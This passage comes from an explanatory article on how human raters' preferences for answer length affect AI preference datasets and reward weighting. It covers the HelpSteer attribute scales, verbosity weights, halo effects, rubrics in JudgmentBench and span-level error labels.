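Signs of an effect might appear in pairs of HelpSteer2 answers that had received equal helpfulness scores in a separate rating. Raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of these pairs. If they were following the rule, they should have chosen the shorter answer in most of those cases, at least where the two answers were also equally correct and well formatted. Even then, they might have preferred the shorter answers without being told to.

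Better agreement between raters isn't good evidence that instructions worked. While collecting HelpSteer2's scores, the team clarified how its guidelines applied to unusual cases, and agreement about verbosity rose from 0.34 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But over the same period it also removed unreliable raters and began keeping only the three closest scores out of as many as five. Such selection alone can raise agreement a great deal. In the pairwise data, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, which raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84 without any rater changing a judgment.

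Training may affect how raters express their preferences. In the 2025 dataset, one company managed the raters for general, science and programming questions, and another managed those for questions in languages other than English. The first group tended to call one answer "better", while the second group's judgments clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, though the questions in other languages may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

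A proper test would randomly assign raters to guidelines with or without the rule on length, and show both groups the same two comparisons:

| Effect of the rule | Short against padded | Short against fuller |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No change |
| Raters penalize padding | Short wins more | No change |
| Raters penalize length | Short wins more | Short wins more |

The second comparison is important because a rule against padding could easily bias raters against detail. That could have happened to the German doctors who preferred the drug information center's short answers to ChatGPT's, since they were instructed to mark down redundant information.

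### Separate scores for separate qualities

Instead of telling raters how much length should count, a developer can ask them to record it and decide later. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, took this approach after finding inaccurate, oversimplified and excessively wordy responses while working with OpenAssistant, an earlier dataset. Volunteers had rated OpenAssistant's answers for quality, creativity and humor. For HelpSteer, raters instead scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

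- Helpfulness: how useful the answer is overall.
- Correctness: whether it is free of errors and covers everything the question requires.
- Coherence: whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition.
- Complexity: how much education a reader would need to understand its language.
- Verbosity: how long and detailed it is for the question asked.

On the verbosity scale, 0 means as concise as possible, 2 means neither especially long nor especially short, and 4 means particularly long or wordy. Raters judge length against what the question calls for, so two answers with the same number of words can get different scores. For a yes-or-no question, "Yes" is succinct, while a reply that restates the question and gives reasons is verbose.

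Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used the same five attributes with more raters per answer. The final dataset leaves out about half of the ratings they collected. The 2025 releases moved away from separate scores. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters make one overall choice and give a short reason, while in *HelpSteer3* (2025), they write free-form feedback on an answer's helpfulness, which other people use to edit the answer.

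| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 200 | About 1,000 | Over 6,400 |
| Selection | English assessment, training course and test on 35 answers | Screening based on HelpSteer's | Degree, work experience or language fluency for specialist questions |
| Size | 37,120 answers | 21,362 answers | 40,476 pairs |
| Raters per item | 1 | At least 3 | 3 to 5 |
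| Average answer, characters | 497 | 1,493 | 1,695 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with: | | | |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | – |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | – |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | – |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | – |
| Character count | 0.20 | 0.08 | – |

The link between verbosity and helpfulness was weak in HelpSteer and almost disappeared in HelpSteer2. Each extra level of verbosity was associated with about 0.27 more points of helpfulness in HelpSteer and 0.10 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity had less influence on HelpSteer2's raters than on HelpSteer's.

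That is possible, but the datasets also differed in many other ways. HelpSteer's questions were mostly business tasks, such as summarizing a document or extracting facts from it, and a single model wrote all the answers. HelpSteer2 used mostly questions people had asked ChatGPT, with answers from several stronger models and some human writers. Its answers were three times as long on average. As with the medical replies, extra length may matter less once answers are already long, so the link between length and helpfulness ratings could weaken even if raters judged as before.

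The guidelines may also have contributed. In one example from HelpSteer2's guidelines, the user asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The reply "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. "There are no religious comments in the paragraph", though equally correct, gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. Raters who studied this example would learn that extra words can make an answer less helpful. They could also conclude that the second reply lost a point because it didn't give the one-word answer requested.

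In HelpSteer, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity scores together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness scores. Correctness alone, which has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, accounts for 72.7%, so verbosity adds almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness once correctness is known. This is consistent with raters caring about content rather than length, but a preference for length could also affect helpfulness scores through correctness. An answer loses correctness points for leaving something out, so a rater who assumes that long answers are complete would give them higher correctness scores.

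### Two answers that swap places

A developer can combine separate scores using any weights. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the five scores, then searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench, a test that uses pairs of answers with known winners. For one model, the best weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and –0.4 for verbosity. Because the verbosity weight is negative, if two answers differ only in their verbosity scores, the less verbose one gets the higher combined score.

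Suppose a rater likes the friendly tone of the padded egg answer and finds the short one a little curt. The rater deducts a point from the padded answer's coherence because it gives the storage time twice. The same weights then produce these totals:

| | Weight | Short | Padded | Fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
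| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total without verbosity | | 6.95 | 7.15 | 7.60 |
| Verbosity | –0.40 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total with verbosity | | 6.95 | 5.95 | 6.40 |

The padded answer scores 0.20 points higher than the short one when verbosity is left out, but 1.00 point lower when it is included. Its repetition then lowers its score twice, under both coherence and verbosity.

The fuller answer also falls behind the short one, which is a worse result. Its advice about refrigeration is useful, but HelpSteer2's verbosity scale scores length due to "rich and insightful detail" the same as length due to repetition. A weight of –0.1 would work better here, putting the fuller answer first with 7.30, the short one second with 6.95 and the padded one last with 6.85. Any weight between about –0.07 and –0.22 gives that order, but a different rater's scores would require a different range.

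The team chose the weight of –0.4 on verbosity because it gave the best results on a test, so it doesn't measure how much people dislike length. The best value for another model was –0.33. When the team trained chatbots with the scores, it combined only helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and left verbosity out.

No choice of weights would correct for errors that raters miss. A rater who believes the wrong egg answer could give it the same scores as the fuller answer, and the wrong answer would then beat the padded one.

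### Scales on which more isn't better

A higher correctness score is always better, but the verbosity score measures only an answer's length, and the best length depends on the question. The best verbosity score may be 0 for a yes-or-no question and 3 for a request for a detailed travel plan.

The weight-loss surgery patients, by contrast, rated length on a scale from far too short to far too long, with the ideal in the middle. On this scale, the fuller egg answer could be rated ideal and the padded one too long, even though they have the same number of words. A developer could then penalize each answer for its distance from the ideal. This would also penalize answers that are too short, which HelpSteer's negative weight can't do.

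HelpSteer2's low correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness is evidence against a simple preference for longer answers, but raters could still have had strong opinions about the right length. A correlation measures only whether helpfulness rises or falls steadily as verbosity increases. If five answers had verbosity scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and helpfulness scores of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, the correlation would be zero even though raters rated the shortest and longest answers lowest.

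On a scale with the ideal in the middle, opposite ratings can cancel out. If one rater finds an answer too short and another finds it equally too long, their average is ideal, although neither is satisfied. Researchers should therefore measure each rater's distance from the ideal before averaging.

### When one impression affects every score

Raters who score each quality separately may not judge each one independently. Because of the halo effect, a rater who likes how an answer reads may also give it a high score for correctness. The separate scores would then contain much of the same bias as a single overall choice.

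The examples in the guidelines show raters how to score each quality separately. In HelpSteer, a summary that only copies the first sentence of a text gets 4 for coherence but 0 for helpfulness. In HelpSteer2, an answer claiming that eczema is a sign of a tainted body and soul gets 3 for coherence and 0 for correctness. These are easy cases because the faults are obvious. An answer with one wrong date would be a better test of whether raters can like the writing and still lower the correctness score.

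High correlations between attributes don't prove a halo effect, since correct answers really are more helpful. But the link between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is so strong that raters' mistakes on the two scales were probably related. Agreement between individual raters was about 0.79 for each attribute. Averaging three raters cancels out some of their individual errors, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average:

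$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92$$

If raters' errors in scoring helpfulness were unrelated to their errors in scoring correctness, the average scores on the two scales should correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the scales measured the same thing. They correlate at 0.94. This small excess suggests that raters who were too generous on one scale tended to be too generous on the other, though the formula behind the 0.92 limit is only approximate for data selected for agreement.

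One possible reason is a halo effect. Another is that a rater who misses an error will score the answer too high for both correctness and helpfulness. Neither reason involves length directly, but both would make a separate correctness score less useful. In *Style Over Substance*, asking crowdworkers about accuracy separately didn't significantly improve their judgments of it, which fits the second reason better.

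Researchers can reduce the halo effect by having people rate one quality at a time. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of methods for evaluating computer-written text, describes research in which collecting ratings for different qualities in separate tasks made the ratings less correlated. Separate tasks also cost more, because raters have to read every text again for each quality. With five qualities and three raters for each, an answer would need 15 readings instead of three.

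Separate tasks might not remove the influence of length. The same survey cites a study in which ratings of summaries on several qualities, including informativeness, correlated with length. That study's authors suggest adjusting such ratings for length. A more direct test would ask one group to rate only the correctness of the short egg answer and another to rate only the correctness of the padded one. A higher score for the padded answer would mean that its length or tone had affected the rating.

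### Checklists and marked errors

A rubric replaces broad scales with a list of specific requirements, each worth a set number of points. *JudgmentBench* can compare rubrics with pairwise comparisons because its lawyers used both. Legal experts had written a rubric for each of 30 tasks, such as drafting a checklist for a share offering. The rubrics awarded points for structure, style and substance, and deducted them for made-up or irrelevant material. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote texts for each task, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate.

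The 51 lawyers scored texts with rubrics for some tasks and compared pairs of texts for the rest. The text intended to be better got the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, while the lawyers preferred it in 66.9% of pairwise comparisons. Rubrics also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per text compared with 1.9 minutes per pair.

The better texts were nearly always the longer ones, which would help any method that rewards length, so this result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it seems. In the reversed pairs, the returning lawyers' preference for the excellent text fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The midpoint of those two figures is 57.0%, only 2.8 points above the rubrics' 54.2%.

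This doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The returning lawyers judged only some of the original kinds of pairs, and making the weaker texts longer may have improved them. The lawyers also didn't apply rubrics to the lengthened texts, so we don't know how much length affected the rubric scores. A fair comparison would use both methods on pairs in which the better text is longer half the time.

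Raters using the rubrics gave two texts of different intended quality the same points on an individual requirement about three-quarters of the time. A list of required points may not capture differences in reasoning or judgment. *JudgmentBench* also cites previous research that found halo effects in rubric scoring, so raters' general impressions can still affect how they score each requirement. However, rubrics show where each point came from, so a developer can check whether a long text earned its score by covering more requirements.

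Raters can also label what is wrong with an answer. HelpSteer2's form has checkboxes for incorrect, irrelevant, missing and repeated information, and lets raters report that they were unsure about correctness because they couldn't verify a key claim. A checked box applies to the whole answer, so a developer can't tell which sentence the rater objected to.

Span-level labels solve this by having raters highlight the exact words at fault, as professional translators do when they mark errors. In the padded egg answer, a rater could mark "Great question!" as irrelevant and the last sentence as repetition. In the wrong answer, the rater could mark "three weeks" as a serious factual error and leave the advice about peeled eggs unmarked. The filler and the error would then have separate labels, and the developer could decide how much each should count.

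Counting errors still puts long answers at a disadvantage, because they have more room for errors even if they are just as reliable sentence by sentence. Dividing the errors by the number of words rewards padding instead. If the wrong answer has two errors in 45 words, adding 45 words of error-free filler would halve its error rate without correcting either of them.
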